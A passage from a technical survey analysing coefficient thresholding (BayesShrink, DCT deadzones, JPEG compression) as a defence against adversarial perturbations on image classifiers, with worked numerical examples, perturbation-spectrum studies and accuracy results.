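where σₓ is the standard deviation of the clean coefficients in that band. The defender sees only the noisy coefficients, but if image and noise are independent, their variances add. BayesShrink therefore takes the mean square of the band's noisy coefficients, subtracts σ² and uses the square root of the remainder as σₓ. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), who use the method in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, write out the remaining case: if the mean square is no greater than σ², the threshold becomes the band's largest magnitude, and soft thresholding zeroes the whole band.

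With σ = 8, BayesShrink sets a threshold of 1 for a coarse band with a mean square of 4,160 (σₓ = 64) and a threshold of 32 for a fine band with a mean square of 68 (σₓ = 2). It therefore changes strong bands very little and sets nearly all coefficients in weak bands to zero.

Chang and colleagues derived the formula for Gaussian noise and for clean coefficients that follow a generalised Gaussian distribution, a family of bell-like curves that includes the Laplacian. They had no closed formula for the best threshold, so they computed it numerically and found that σ²/σₓ gave an expected squared error within 5% of the minimum over the range of shapes they tested. On real photographs, its error was typically within 5 or 6% of that of the best soft threshold, though up to 20% worse on highly detailed images with little noise. Small mistakes in δ have little effect on the squared error, because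 the error curve is very flat near its minimum.

The same formula causes problems when used as a defence. A perturbation of 8 on a coarse coefficient passes through a threshold of 1 intact. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since an attacker computes the perturbation from the image. The formula also treats any energy above σ² as part of the image, so an attack can lower the threshold by adding energy. If it raises the fine band's mean square from 68 to 164, with σ still set at 8, the estimate of σₓ rises from 2 to 10 and the threshold falls from 32 to 6.4.

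BayesShrink also loses the guarantee that soft thresholding never increases the distance between two images, because the proof requires the same δ for both. If every coefficient in a band has magnitude 10, σₓ is 6 and the threshold is 10.7, so the whole band becomes zero. If every magnitude is 12 instead, the threshold drops to 7.2 and each coefficient keeps a magnitude of 4.8, so a difference of 2 per coefficient before thresholding becomes a difference of 4.8 after it.

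### What the optimality theorems assume

Donoho (1995), in *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*, proves that soft thresholding at the universal threshold comes close to the best that any method can achieve. The model is yᵢ = cᵢ + σzᵢ, where the cᵢ are the clean coefficients and the zᵢ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The central bound on the expected squared error is

E‖ĉ − c‖₂² ≤ (2 ln n + 1) · (σ² + Σ min(cᵢ², σ²)),

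where ĉ holds the coefficients after thresholding. The sum on the right is the error of an ideal procedure that knows in advance which clean coefficients exceed σ. It keeps those, at an expected cost of σ² each, and deletes the others, at a cost of cᵢ² each.

For the edge block with its mean subtracted and σ = 8, the sum is 4 × 64 = 256 and the bound is about 2,980. The noise has an expected energy of 4,096, so the theorem guarantees an improvement here. For a signal with 50,176 coefficients, the bound's multiplying factor is 22.6, which makes the guarantee much looser.

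The bound holds for any image, but only on average over the noise. An attacker needs only one perturbation that works, so the theorem applies to a defence only to the extent that perturbations resemble random noise.

Donoho also considers noise chosen by a "clever opponent" to do the most damage while changing each coefficient by at most δ. Soft thresholding at δ then recovers each clean coefficient cᵢ with an error of at most min(|cᵢ|, 2δ). If the opponent pushes the observed value into the deadzone, the error is |cᵢ|. Otherwise, the opponent's change and the shrinkage each contribute at most δ. The total squared error is therefore at most Σ min(cᵢ², 4δ²). For a wide range of signal classes, no method can guarantee a total squared error below a quarter of the largest value of this bound within the class, because the opponent can make two different clean signals produce identical observations,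 and any method must give the same answer for both.

This result needs no randomness, which suits adversarial perturbations, but an attacker's budget limits the change to each pixel, not to each coefficient. Raising all 64 pixels of a block by 8 changes the DC coefficient by 64. To cover every such case with one threshold, δ would have to be 64 instead of 23. Some learned-dictionary defences use similar worst-case thresholds.

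At δ = 64, soft thresholding adds 16,384 of squared error to the edge block even without an attack, four times the most an attacker could add to the undefended block. The theorem's worst-case bound for the same block is 50,741. The bound is so large because it covers an attacker who can change all 64 coefficients by 64 at once, for a total energy of 262,144, whereas a budget of 8 per pixel limits the total to 4,096.

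## What a perturbation looks like after the transform

A deadzone can remove a perturbation only where the perturbation is small. Yuan and He argue that it is small everywhere because attack noise is white noise and stays white after the transform. White noise here means pixel changes that average zero, have equal variance σ² and are uncorrelated. Such noise does stay white because the transform T is orthonormal. The covariance matrix of the pixel changes is σ²I, so the covariance matrix of their coefficients is T(σ²I)Tᵀ = σ²I.

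Yuan and He do not directly measure whether attack noise is white. They show that the deadzone brings clean and attacked images closer together, but that would also happen if the perturbation sat only in the fine-detail coefficients, in which case it would not be white.

### The favourable case: independent random signs

Suppose every pixel in an 8 × 8 block moves up or down by ε, with a separate coin flip for each pixel. The resulting change in one coefficient is b = Σ ψⱼeⱼ. Its mean is zero, and since the signs are independent, the variances of the 64 terms simply add:

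Var(b) = ε² Σ ψⱼ² = ε².

Every basis function has length one, so each coefficient, from the block mean to the finest checkerboard, has a standard deviation of ε.

Each noise coefficient is a sum of 64 small independent terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve. With ε = 8, a threshold of 23 (the universal threshold for one block) is 2.9 standard deviations from zero, so noise coefficients rarely exceed it. Where the clean coefficients are close to zero, hard thresholding keeps about 4% of the noise energy.

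Thresholding leaves the noise on the coefficients it keeps. If the image determines which 6 of the 64 coefficients are kept, they carry an expected 6/64 of the perturbation's energy, or about 9%, so the perturbation's length falls to 31% of its original value. This estimate is too low if the noise determines which coefficients are kept. In a block that contains only noise, the six largest coefficients hold about 42% of the energy.

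At ε = 8, the total energy is 4,096 per block regardless of the signs. The signs, which the attacker chooses, determine only how that energy is distributed among the coefficients.

### The worst case for a single coefficient

Hölder's inequality limits how far one coefficient can move. The sum of the products of two lists is at most the largest magnitude in one list times the sum of the magnitudes in the other, so

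|ψᵀe| ≤ ‖e‖∞ · ‖ψ‖₁ ≤ ε‖ψ‖₁.

The perturbation e = ε · sgn(ψ) reaches this limit. It has the same form as the optimal attack on a linear classifier, with the basis function ψ in place of the weights.

For the blockwise DCT, ‖ψ‖₁ is easy to compute because ψ is the product of a horizontal and a vertical cosine. The magnitudes in a single cosine row add up to 2.83 for indices 0 and 4, 2.61 for indices 2 and 6, and 2.56 for odd indices. Multiplying two of these sums gives values between 6.6 and 8. At ε = 8, the cases compare as follows:

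| Signs of the perturbation | Coefficient | Size | Share of the block's energy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Independent and random | Any | 8 (typical) | 1.6% |
| Signs of ψ, with u and v both odd | The matching one | 53 | 67% |
| Left half down, right half up | S(1,0) | 58 | 82% |
| All up | S(0,0) | 64 | 100% |

A perturbation shaped like one basis function puts at least two thirds of its energy into one coefficient. That coefficient is more than twice the threshold of 23, even though each pixel changes by only 8.

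The uniform shift in the last row is the extreme case, changing only the block mean. In a block with a mean brightness of 100, it raises the DC coefficient from 800 to 864, and no sensible threshold would zero a coefficient that large. Brightening one block by 8% may not fool a classifier, but an attack can brighten some blocks and darken others, and the deadzone leaves the resulting patchwork intact.

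Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use the same inequality and conclude that basis functions with a small ‖ψ‖₁ should work better. Localised functions have a small ‖ψ‖₁. The finest Haar wavelets cover 2 × 2 pixels with values of ±½, so their ‖ψ‖₁ is 2 and a budget of 8 can change their coefficients by at most 16, which is below the threshold. But the Haar wavelets that span the whole block have a ‖ψ‖₁ of 8, the same as the DC pattern.

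The signs don't have to match a pattern exactly to produce a large coefficient. Suppose neighbouring signs agree three times out of four, a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further pixel across or down. The change in the DC coefficient then has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 8, and exceeds 23 in either direction in about a quarter of all blocks.

### What "high-frequency" means in the measurements

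*Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018), an early paper on compression as a defence, differs from Yuan and He in describing perturbations as often high in frequency and low in magnitude. That would explain why JPEG's rounding removes many of them. The paper adds that the lower-frequency part remains.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image, kept the perturbations that fooled the classifier and averaged the magnitudes of their Fourier coefficients. For a classifier with ordinary training, the average was uniform across frequencies, as it would be for white noise. They also describe these perturbations as more high-frequency, which is consistent with a uniform spectrum because the comparison is with photographs, whose energy is mostly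 at low frequencies.

Several later reports of high-frequency perturbations have a similar problem, because white noise would produce much the same result:

- Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, compared wavelet transforms of clean and attacked images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and saw most of the perturbation in the detail bands. They give no figures, but three of the four bands at each level are detail bands, so white noise would have 75% of its energy there.
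- Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, ran PGD with a budget of 4 on classifiers of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The perturbations' power rose towards high frequencies. But they added up the power over all orientations, and there are far more Fourier coefficients at high frequencies than at low ones. In a 224 × 224 image, white noise would have about 59% of its energy between 56 and 112 cycles per image and less than 0.1% below 3.5.
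- *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) measures the change in each amplitude as a percentage of the clean image's amplitude. A change of 8 is 2% of an amplitude of 400 and 200% of an amplitude of 4, so an even perturbation appears to do most of its damage at high frequencies.

*Appendix for LEA2*, by Qian, He and colleagues, maps perturbations of images from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, onto the 64 frequencies of the 8 × 8 DCT. It counts the first 10 frequencies as low and the last 28 as high. Perturbations from PGD and from MI-FGSM, an iterated FGSM with momentum, were concentrated in the high frequencies, with almost nothing in the low ones. This is harder to reconcile with white noise, which would have 16% of its energy in the low frequencies.

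Thresholding usually works well against high-frequency perturbations, because photographs have few large coefficients at those frequencies and the deadzone sets most of the coefficients there to zero. However, concentrating a perturbation in fewer frequencies makes its individual coefficients larger. If a block's whole perturbation energy of 4,096 were spread evenly over the 28 highest frequencies, each coefficient would have a standard deviation of 12. Assuming a bell curve and clean coefficients near zero, a threshold of 23 would then let through about 31% of the energy, compared with 4% for white noise. The defender would need a higher threshold, which would remove more fine detail.

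### What an average spectrum leaves out

Thresholding depends on how often single coefficients become large, which published spectra rarely report. Even a perfectly flat average spectrum would not establish that the deadzone works. For example, a perturbation might change a coefficient by 64 in one block out of 64 and leave it alone in the others. The mean square of that change is 64, the same as for random signs with ε = 8, but a threshold of 23 would remove nearly all of the random noise and none of this perturbation.

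There is some evidence that perturbations have structure beyond their frequency content. *DUNE* (2026), a study of protecting photographs against face-swapping, tested plain PGD perturbations computed against face recognition networks, with a budget of 16 and 256 × 256 images. It split each colour channel of the perturbation into singular components, each of which is one column profile multiplied by one row profile. A median of 10 or 11 components out of 256 held 27–28% of the energy. For white noise, the largest 11 would hold about 15%.

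These perturbations were clearly not white, although most of their energy was still spread over many components. The result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. Singular components are also fitted to each perturbation, whereas DCT basis functions are fixed, so the largest DCT coefficients could be less dominant than the largest singular components.

### How the dataset and the training change the spectrum

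Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that the spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset, and that the perturbations are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. They attacked ResNet-18 classifiers with PGD, using a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version with 64 × 64-pixel images. They then took the gradient of the highest logit with respect to the perturbation, applied the DCT and averaged over the validation images.

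The gradient was strongest towards the high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low and middle frequencies on the two ImageNet datasets. The difference persisted with another architecture, resized images and ℓ2 attacks, so image size is unlikely to explain it.

A second experiment suggests why the datasets differ. Maiya and colleagues trained classifiers while randomly deleting 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The ImageNet classifiers evidently relied much more on coarse content than the CIFAR-10 classifiers did, so an attacker has more to gain from changing it.

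These maps describe the gradient, though, and an ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's signs. Maiya and colleagues say that the perturbation's spectrum is proportional to the gradient's. That holds for a single ℓ2 step, but taking signs changes the spectrum. They acknowledge elsewhere that it moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies.

For example, if the gradient in a block is exactly the basis function for S(1,0), its signs form a sharp vertical edge. With ε = 8, this edge has coefficients of magnitude 58, 20, 14 and 12. A threshold of 23 removes the three smaller coefficients, which came from taking the signs, and keeps the 58.

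Taking signs also weakens correlations. If two gradient entries are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ, their signs have a correlation of (2/π) · arcsin ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.33. FGSM and PGD perturbations should therefore be closer to white noise than the gradients used to compute them. This may be why, on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found a flat spectrum while Maiya and colleagues found a high-frequency gradient.

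Using the full budget on every pixel does not by itself create fine detail, although *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) suggests that it does for FGSM. A uniform shift also uses the full budget on every pixel, yet it contains no high frequencies. The same paper compares FGSM with a smooth sine pattern of equal amplitude on a photograph of peppers. With the sine pattern added, the paper's high-frequency detector stayed within 1% of its reading on the clean image.

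The spectrum of a perturbation depends on how the classifier was trained as well as on the dataset. In Yin and colleagues' measurements, adversarial training moved the perturbations towards low frequencies, until their spectrum resembled that of natural images. Qian and colleagues report the same shift, as does *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which averaged the spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations over 2,000 test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also found less high-frequency content in perturbations against an adversarially trained classifier than in those against an ordinary one.

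Thresholding removes less of the perturbation when it is combined with adversarial training, because perturbations that fool an adversarially trained classifier look more like image content.

Huang, Lin and colleagues also trained classifiers on images with the high frequencies removed. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier reached 92.03% accuracy on clean images but only 0.05% under PGD with a budget of 8. The perturbations had moved into the low frequencies that the classifier used.

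Attackers can also deliberately produce low-frequency perturbations. Maiya and colleagues cite low-frequency attacks by Guo, Frank and Weinberger, and work by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker in which such attacks often succeeded against defended models. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) get a similar effect by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and changing the code instead of the pixels. On 100 ImageNet-style images, their perturbations were concentrated near zero frequency, while those of pixel-based attacks extended to higher frequencies.

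These perturbations also survived cleaning better. Those computed on a ResNet-50 succeeded 63.9% of the time after DiffPure, which cleans images by adding noise and removing it with a generative model, compared with 35.5% for the next best attack. This comparison probably overstates the new attack's advantage, because the attack penalises changes above the nominal budget of 16 but does not forbid them, and the reported image quality corresponds to a root mean square change of about 20 grey levels. The autoencoder alone, without any attack, changes the image by about 13.

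### Where the energy is and where the damage comes from

A perturbation can have most of its energy at one set of frequencies and do most of its damage at another. Huang, Lin and colleagues measured the damage by filtering the perturbation, adding what was left to the clean image and recording the classifier's accuracy. For ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part did more damage than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the low-frequency part did more.

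The CIFAR-100 result is compatible with Qian and colleagues' finding that the perturbation's energy there is mostly at high frequencies, because a small low-frequency component could do more harm than a large high-frequency one if the classifier is more sensitive to it. The thresholding deadzone could then remove most of the energy and still leave the most harmful part.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* by filtering the whole attacked image. They attacked CIFAR-10 images using PGD with a budget of 8, then kept only the lowest frequencies and gradually added higher ones. With only low frequencies, accuracy was nearly identical on clean and attacked images. As they added higher frequencies, the accuracy of convolutional networks on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell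 to zero. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so they attribute the attack's strength to the middle and high frequencies.

However, a classifier that barely recognises filtered clean images has little accuracy left to lose. In tests by Huang, Lin and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 correctly classified 17.93% of clean CIFAR-10 images from only the 8 × 8 square of lowest Fourier frequencies, and guessing would give 10%. The small gap at low frequencies is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation is harmless there. Filtering only the perturbation avoids this problem and is closer to what a deadzone does when it retains the image's large coefficients.

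The architecture seems to matter too. Chen and colleagues found a gap of 10–20 percentage points even at low frequencies for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. A defence tuned on convolutional networks may therefore protect a transformer less well.

### How a perturbation can resemble noise and still follow the gradient

Yuan and He appear to contradict themselves. They first observe that trained networks withstand random noise, and say that attack noise has a sophisticated pattern that the defence must destroy. Later they call the same noise white, but if the perturbation were random, it would hardly fool the classifier.

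In Qian and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier, PGD with a budget of 4 grey levels succeeded 82.10% of the time. Gaussian noise reached a comparable 73.78% with a standard deviation of about 26 grey levels, more than six times PGD's largest change to any pixel.

A perturbation e can be white, meaning that its entries are uncorrelated with each other, and still align perfectly with the classifier's gradient g. The damage depends on this alignment because a small perturbation changes the score by roughly gᵀe.

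If coin flips decide the signs of the earlier linear classifier's 3,072 weights, all of magnitude 0.01, the optimal attack copies those signs and is therefore random too. Without access to the weights, no statistical test could distinguish it from random noise. Yet at a budget of 8 it moves the score by 0.96, while a fresh set of random signs typically moves it by 0.017. Even if only 55% of the signs match, the score moves by about 0.096, more than five times the typical effect of random noise.

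The same holds after the transform. An orthonormal transform preserves inner products, so

gᵀe = Σ GₖEₖ,

where Gₖ and Eₖ are the coefficients of the gradient and the perturbation. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, use the Fourier version of Gₖ to measure which frequencies a classifier is sensitive to, and find that the answer depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. In the coin-flip example, E is a positive multiple of G, so every product GₖEₖ is positive or zero. The perturbation's energy is spread evenly over the coefficients, as the white-noise assumption requires, but all of them push the score in the same direction.

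Thresholding reduces the effect of such a perturbation. If the image determines which coefficients survive and 6 out of every 64 do, the change in the score falls from 0.96 to about 0.09. The effect of random noise falls by a smaller factor, from 0.017 to about 0.005, because its contributions already partly cancelled. But the remaining adversarial perturbation still changes the score about five times as much as random noise does without any defence. An attacker who knows which coefficients survive can change the score even more by concentrating the perturbation budget on them.

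## When image content survives the thresholding

Thresholding damages an image even when nobody has attacked it. Let aᵢ be the coefficients of a clean image x, and let x̂ be the image after thresholding. Since the transform preserves energy, the squared error after hard thresholding is exactly the energy of the zeroed coefficients:

‖x̂ − x‖₂² = Σ aᵢ², summed over the coefficients with |aᵢ| ≤ δ.

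Soft thresholding adds Kδ² for the K retained coefficients, so its total error is Σ min(aᵢ², δ²), summed over all coefficients.

These formulas depend only on the sizes of the coefficients. A feature of the image survives if its coefficients exceed the threshold, so a plainly visible feature may be lost because all of its coefficients are too small.

### Three blocks at two thresholds

The examples here apply two thresholds from earlier to three 8 × 8 blocks. The first, 23, is the universal threshold for one block at a budget of 8. The second, 64, is the most that this budget can change any coefficient. The block means survive in every case, so the figures below exclude them.

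The first block is the strong edge, with pixels 60 grey levels above and below the mean. The smallest of its four coefficients has a magnitude of 87, so hard thresholding keeps all four at both thresholds and reproduces the block exactly.

The second block has the same edge at a tenth of the contrast, 6 grey levels either side of the mean. Its coefficients are also a tenth as large, about 43, 15, 10 and 9. At δ = 23 only the first survives, which turns the edge into a smooth ramp. The jump between the two middle columns shrinks from 12 grey levels to 3. At δ = 64 the block becomes flat.

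The third block is a fine checkerboard texture, with pixels alternating between 3 above and 3 below the mean. It has 16 non-zero coefficients, the largest about 20, so both thresholds remove the texture completely.

| Block | δ | Retained | Squared error, hard | Squared error, soft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong edge (±60) | 23 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 2,116 |
| Strong edge (±60) | 64 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 16,384 |
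| Weak edge (±6) | 23 | 1 of 4 | 412 | 941 |
| Weak edge (±6) | 64 | 0 of 4 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Checkerboard (±3) | 23 | 0 of 16 | 576 | 576 |
| Checkerboard (±3) | 64 | 0 of 16 | 576 | 576 |

At δ = 23, an edge in this position keeps at least one of its four coefficients if its jump exceeds about 6 grey levels, but it keeps all four only if the jump exceeds 32. At δ = 64, these limits rise to 18 and 89. If the jump falls between the two limits, hard thresholding blurs the edge.

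The deadzone also treats texture and attacks alike. If an attacker adds the same checkerboard pattern to a flat block at the full budget of 8, the pattern's largest coefficient is about 53. A threshold of 23 therefore removes the real texture but keeps most of the fake one.

### Picture quality is a poor guide to accuracy

Engineers often measure picture quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel and a higher result is better. Erasing the checkerboard gives a good score, 38.6 decibels, even though a classifier that needed the checkerboard to distinguish two fabrics can no longer tell them apart. Soft thresholding of the strong edge at δ = 64 gives a bad score, 24.0 decibels, but the edge is still in place, with its central jump reduced from 120 grey levels to 62.

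People are a poor guide too. *Deep Selector-JPEG* (2023) puts the loss of classification accuracy at about 8–10% for JPEG quality 10, a setting that human viewers may still find acceptable. (JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower numbers mean coarser rounding.)

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show a more extreme version of this on CIFAR-10. They split images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original, and a high-frequency part, which people can barely make out. For eight images, a ResNet-18 misclassified the low-frequency part but classified the high-frequency part correctly. They chose these images to illustrate the effect, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common it is.

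*DeepN-JPEG* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example. Removing the six highest-frequency components of the blockwise DCT changed a network's answer from "junco" to "robin", although the two pictures look nearly identical. But the network had originally given "junco" a probability of only 18.94%, so a small change was enough to alter its answer.

### How much fine detail classifiers need

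When a classifier can use only some of the frequencies in everyday photographs, the low ones are the most useful. *CNNs for JPEGs* (2023) trained classifiers on 32 of the 64 DCT coefficients in each colour channel, using a subset of ImageNet. The lowest 32 gave the best accuracy and the highest 32 the worst. A mixture of the 16 lowest and 16 highest came second, ahead of the middle 32.

Thresholding selects coefficients by size, which depends only partly on frequency. Liu and colleagues compared the two criteria by dividing the 64 frequencies into three groups, once by the typical size of their coefficients and once by their position in JPEG's table. They then rounded one group at a time more coarsely. For the middle and high groups, accuracy stayed higher when the grouping was by size. This supports thresholding over a plain blur, although they measured typical sizes across a whole dataset,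 and a deadzone applies to each coefficient separately.

The closest test of what happens when faint detail disappears but strong edges remain comes from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They used a bilateral filter, which smooths out small variations in brightness and mostly preserves large jumps. On 800 ImageNet photographs it removed about half of the high-frequency energy. They then asked people and networks to sort photographs into 16 broad categories, and compared accuracy on filtered and original images:

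| Observer | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---:|
| People | 98% |
| CLIP ViT (a transformer trained on images and captions) | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 93% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small network) | 76% |

A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, and sixteen broad categories are much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's thousand classes, so the losses could well be larger on harder tasks. Judging by the table, a defender may also lose less clean accuracy by choosing a newer classifier than by tuning δ.

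The effect of filtering on accuracy also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter had minimal effect on five collections of everyday images. It lowered accuracy substantially on five collections of aerial and satellite images, probably because surface patterns distinguish many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas. On medical images, accuracy fell moderately for tissue and blood cells but little for retinas and skin. Training may explain part of the difference, because the networks for everyday images were pretrained on ImageNet and the others were trained from scratch.

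Fine-grained tasks, whose classes differ only in small details, are another difficult case. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) blurred 518 × 518 images from one such task. A small blur removed only imperceptible noise, but accuracy collapsed once the blur was wide enough to erode edges. Removing low frequencies instead reduced accuracy much more gradually.

Small images are vulnerable because an important feature may cover only a pixel or two. In a CIFAR-10 picture, an animal's eye or a truck's headlight can be a single bright pixel. If that pixel stands out from a flat block by 95 grey levels, its energy spreads across so many coefficients that none except the mean exceeds 23. Thresholding erases the spot and makes the whole block about 1.5 levels brighter. At δ = 64, no isolated pixel in a flat block can survive, however bright it is.

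### Accuracy under increasing JPEG compression

Few studies vary δ directly, but many vary JPEG quality, which widens or narrows the deadzone at every frequency. Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, tested nine classifiers on ImageNet at qualities from 10 to 90. Here are four of them, with accuracy in per cent:

| Classifier | Uncompressed | Quality 50 | Quality 20 | Quality 10 |
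|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EfficientNet B3 | 83.98 | 82.67 | 81.11 | 77.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.31 | 74.43 | 71.20 | 63.43 |
| VGG-19 | 73.44 | 71.99 | 68.08 | 59.27 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.72 | 69.47 | 65.55 | 57.23 |

Accuracy falls slowly at first and then quickly as compression increases. ResNet-50 loses less than one percentage point between no compression and quality 50, but nearly eight between quality 20 and quality 10.

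These figures give a rough idea of what a fixed threshold would do. With JPEG's usual brightness table, the smallest rounding step at quality 10 is 50, so the narrowest deadzone runs from −25 to 25, and most are much wider. Hard thresholding at δ = 23 deletes fewer brightness coefficients than JPEG at quality 10 and doesn't round the rest, so on images of the same size it should reduce accuracy less than the last column indicates. A threshold of 64 is harder to compare, because it is wider than JPEG's deadzones at low frequencies and narrower at high ones.

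Other studies report larger losses at mild settings. *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (2024) found that a ResNet-50 with 79.0% accuracy lost 1.9% at quality 90 and 3.1% at quality 80. Ehrlich and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost nothing at quality 90 and 0.2 points at quality 80. The two networks had different weights. Ehrlich and colleagues also compressed each photograph before shrinking it to the classifier's input size, which probably averaged out some of the errors. A defence that thresholds the image after shrinking it would not have that benefit.

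Removing a perturbation has to be balanced against preserving the image's content. When Prakash and colleagues compressed attacked ImageNet photographs more and more strongly, accuracy first rose as the rounding removed the perturbation, then fell as it removed the objects' features. They found that the perturbations weren't concentrated on the objects, so their version of JPEG rounds mildly where an object is likely and coarsely elsewhere. Thresholding with a single δ applies the same rule to the object and its background.

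### Why retraining recovers accuracy

A classifier can fail on a thresholded image because thresholding has removed information it needs, or because the image no longer looks like its training images. Retraining helps only with the second problem.

Suppose every ship has two coefficients of 50 and 20, and every truck has 40 and 0. The linear classifier with the widest margin uses the score a₁ + 2a₂ − 65, which is 25 for ships and −25 for trucks. Hard thresholding at δ = 23 deletes the second coefficient. The ship's score falls to −15, so the classifier labels every ship a truck, even though the first coefficient still distinguishes the two. A classifier trained on thresholded images would learn the score a₁ − 45 and get both right, but with less room for error, because the distance between the classes has shrunk from 22 to 10. If ships and trucks had differed only in the second coefficient,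 thresholding would have made them identical and retraining could not have helped.

Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues (2023), in *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because compression removes information and how much because compressed images are unfamiliar to it. Their classifier, a Swin-T transformer, was 81% accurate on original ImageNet photographs and 59.5% accurate on photographs compressed to 0.1 bits per pixel with BPG, a newer format than JPEG. After 30 more epochs (passes through the training set) on compressed photographs, its accuracy on them rose to 73%. Further training on the original photographs brought no gain, so the improvement came from adapting to compression. Unfamiliarity therefore accounted for about 63% of the loss, and the remaining 8 points are at least partly due to lost information.

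Ehrlich and colleagues found a similar recovery with JPEG when they continued training each classifier on photographs compressed at random qualities. At quality 10, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 63.43% to 73.18%, and VGG-19's from 59.27% to 69.50%. Some of this gain may come from the extra training alone, since ResNet-50 also improved by 1.2 points at quality 90, where compression had not reduced its accuracy. EfficientNet B3 gained 2.5 points at quality 10 but lost 0.9 at quality 90, so adapting a classifier to compressed images can reduce its accuracy on high-quality ones.

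Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that coarse content holds far more usable information than an ordinary classifier takes from it. The ordinary ResNet-18 of Huang, Lin and colleagues recognised only about 18% of images from their lowest frequencies. In a similar but not identical test, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images containing only about the 50 lowest frequencies, and it correctly classified 61.67% of the complete test images. Including more frequencies in training raised accuracy to 77.14%. Training on high frequencies alone gave 20.02% at best, and often no better than guessing.

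Retraining may also explain why texture seems essential in some studies and dispensable in others. Şirin and colleagues trained a new network for each level of filtering and found that they could remove up to 87.5% of the high-frequency coefficients without losing accuracy. Even accuracy on tissue and terrain images, which people would distinguish by texture, hardly changed. Accuracy on fabrics and CIFAR-10 fell noticeably only near the heaviest filtering. Burgert and colleagues filtered only the test images and saw large losses on aerial images.

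Two studies trained classifiers on images with small DCT coefficients removed, which is closer to the defence. Bafna and colleagues kept only about 5% of each image's coefficients. Accuracy fell by under 1% on MNIST, where they kept the 40 largest, and by under 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST, where they kept the 35 largest. They expected a larger loss on ImageNet, because large images are less sparse, and used an ordinary pretrained network there instead of training one on thresholded images.

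Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2018), in *Distortion Robust Image Classification Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, applied hard thresholding to each training image with a random δ between 0 and 50, using one DCT for the whole image. They then tested the network, a VGG16, without any thresholding:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training on thresholded images |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.43% | 86.97% |
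| CIFAR-100 | 67.49% | 65.39% |
| ImageNet | 92.60% | 87.50% |

The ImageNet figures are very high for a VGG16, so they presumably measure how often the right class is among the top five predictions. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly for CIFAR and more for ImageNet, but the network was much more accurate when detail was missing. On blurred CIFAR-10 images its accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 61.43% after ordinary training, although it had not been trained on blurred images. Hossain and colleagues also changed another part of the training, but without that change the accuracy was still 76.41%.

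Accuracy can even improve if training adjusts the rounding as well as the classifier. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) placed a JPEG-like rounding layer in front of the classifier and trained the two together. This raised accuracy by up to 1.53% on CIFAR-100 and by up to 20.90% on fine-grained tasks. Unlike a fixed δ, such a layer can learn small steps for the frequencies that matter to the task.

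With a fixed rule, some loss usually remains. *End-to-End Optimization of JPEG-Based Deep Learning Process for Image Classification* (2023) retrained classifiers for each JPEG quality on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, and accuracy still rose with quality on all three. Retraining also gives up the convenience of using an existing classifier unchanged. It can still be worthwhile, because Guo and colleagues found that two other image-cleaning methods were particularly effective defences when the network had trained on cleaned images.

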